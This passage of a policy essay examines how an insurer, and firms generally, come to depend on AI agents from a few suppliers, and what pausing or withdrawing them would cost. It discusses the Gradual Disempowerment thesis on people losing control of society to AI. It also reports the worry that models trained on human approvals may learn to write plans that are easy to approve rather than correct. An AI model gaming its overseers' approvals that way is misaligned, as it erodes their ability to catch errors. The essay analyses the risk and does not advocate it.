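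Counting beginners may also miss part of the loss. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which novices acquire tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and later pass it on. If automation leads the best experts to take on fewer novices, some novices in the model learn from weaker experts instead, and expertise grows more slowly even if just as many novices find jobs. Expertise grows faster if automation lets the best experts run larger operations and take on more novices.

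### Few suppliers

If most firms use models from the same few suppliers, one failure could affect many of them at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey of 100 large companies, whose technology executives expected OpenAI to receive 53% of their spending on models in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, conducted the survey. heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports 2025 figures from another investment firm, Menlo Ventures, which put Anthropic first with 32%, OpenAI second with 25% and Google third with 20%. The surveys disagree about who leads, but the same three companies have 89% of the market in the first and 77% in the second.

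In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 81% of large firms were testing or using at least three families of models. This makes switching easier, but a firm that uses one model for claims and another for marketing may never have tested the marketing model on a claim. Different vendors' claims agents may also run on the same model, so changing vendors would not always help.

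The other suppliers would need enough computing capacity as well. If a supplier with 53% of spending stopped, the others would have to grow from 47% of the market to all of it, slightly more than doubling their business. Spending is only a rough guide to computing capacity, but few suppliers are likely to have that much to spare, so some customers would have to wait.

### Going back before anyone has to

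An insurer that sees this danger could bring people back while they are still easy to find. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such choices put a company at a competitive disadvantage. They describe how people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power, because AI becomes better or cheaper than people in one role after another. Companies that keep strict human oversight would be slower than competitors that don't, and might eventually go out of business.

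Kulveit and colleagues also expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they think AI will soon replace it. The skill then becomes scarcer, which makes AI more necessary. They think governments may not stop the process, because companies that profit from it will use their growing wealth to influence policy.

The insurer's figures give an idea of how strong the pressure might be. It handles 12,000 claims a year, which cost about $333 each with the old team and $125 each with agents. The $208 difference is about 4% of an average claim of $5,000. An insurer that went back alone would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits, but it could probably survive. A bookkeeping firm would find it harder because its customers pay mostly for labour.

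An insurer that goes back early and alone has higher costs than its competitors every year. If all insurers go back together, this disadvantage disappears because their competitors' costs rise too, but the shortage of experienced staff makes the return slower and harder.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge of the job that supervision requires. For example, people who receive a constant stream of approval requests start to approve them without reading them. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, it may learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

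If a whole sector took functions back at once, every organisation would need these supervisors as trainers. Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from users' own accounts and early studies, and the trials with experienced doctors don't settle how much skill such people lose. Mitchell and colleagues, like HAIF, recommend regular work without AI, which would also help supervisors keep up with changes in the job.

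### Reasons to expect less trouble

Competition also hurts firms whose agents do poor work. Ford, for example, brought in experienced engineers when its automated quality systems disappointed, and about a third of employers that cut jobs because of AI said in surveys that they had restored some. Taking work back early keeps some people trained and reduces the number of firms that would have to do so in a crisis. But these firms could still hire skilled people and choose how much work to take back. Firms whose agents work well have no such reason to take work back, and they may be the least prepared to lose those agents.

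People have given up many skills without harm, such as weaving cloth and doing long calculations by hand. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator still needs someone who understands what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly take over that part too. Another difference is that a calculator keeps working after its maker goes bankrupt, but a supplier can switch off a rented model for all its customers on the same day. An insurer that runs its own copy of a model is safer, although a court could still order it to stop using it.

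Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks for permission. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents keep changing.

Organisations can often switch to another supplier's model, as US federal agencies did when they had to give up Anthropic's products. But switching doesn't help if a court requires humans to make the decisions or if a security flaw affects every model.

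*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A government ban or the collapse of a large supplier would interrupt it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore more useful for explaining how firms become dependent on AI than for predicting what happens when they suddenly lose it.

### What a pause would stop

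People who propose pausing or stopping AI may mean any of three measures, only one of which requires people to take work back.

| Measure | Effect on the insurer's agents | Who handles the claims | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the development of new models | They keep running | The same agents | People's skills continue to fade |
| Withdraw one model | They move to another model | Agents on the new model | Too little computing capacity, or an untested replacement |
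| Withdraw agents from work already handed over | They stop | People | Too few experienced staff |

A halt to development would deprive the insurer of better agents in future but leave it the ones it has, so the claim that businesses can't manage without AI is not a good argument against a halt. But a halt would not make firms less dependent on AI. They could keep handing work to existing models during the pause, which would make it harder for a government to withdraw agents later.

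Withdrawing one model is feasible within months if its users have tested a replacement. Rules that require exit plans help, but they apply to each firm separately. A hundred insurers could each have a sound plan to move to the same second supplier, even though that supplier could not serve them all. A supervisor would notice this only by adding up the demand across all the plans.

Withdrawing agents entirely from insurance claims would take years. The estimate for one insurer two years after handover was 13 to 40 months, based on a normal labour market and agents that kept working while people trained. If a government ordered every insurer to stop using agents within a year, many claims would go unpaid, so the government would probably have to grant extensions. Insurers that expected extensions would have little reason to prepare. A government could make the order more credible by starting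 with the decisions that can do the most harm, such as those on serious injuries, and letting agents continue to handle windscreen claims.

Keeping some people in practice would be the most helpful preparation. If the insurer keeps six handlers as well as its four supervisors, it has to recruit 30 people instead of 36. That is only a sixth fewer, but the six handlers, who still handle claims every day, are enough to train all 30. If every insurer did this, they could all start training at the same time without hiring each other's experts, although their own experts would have less time for claims.

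A single insurer has little reason to pay for this reserve unless it expects to need the function back soon. The six people cost it a net $375,000 a year if its vendor charges by the claim, and competitors could hire them away in a crisis, so each insurer would rather its competitors paid to keep trained people. A government that wants to be able to withdraw agents would therefore probably have to require such a reserve or help to pay for it. If agents did half of American claims work, equal to about 4,900 teams of 40, the reserve would cost about $1.8 billion a year, or 15% of the difference between the cost of the old teams and the price of the agents.
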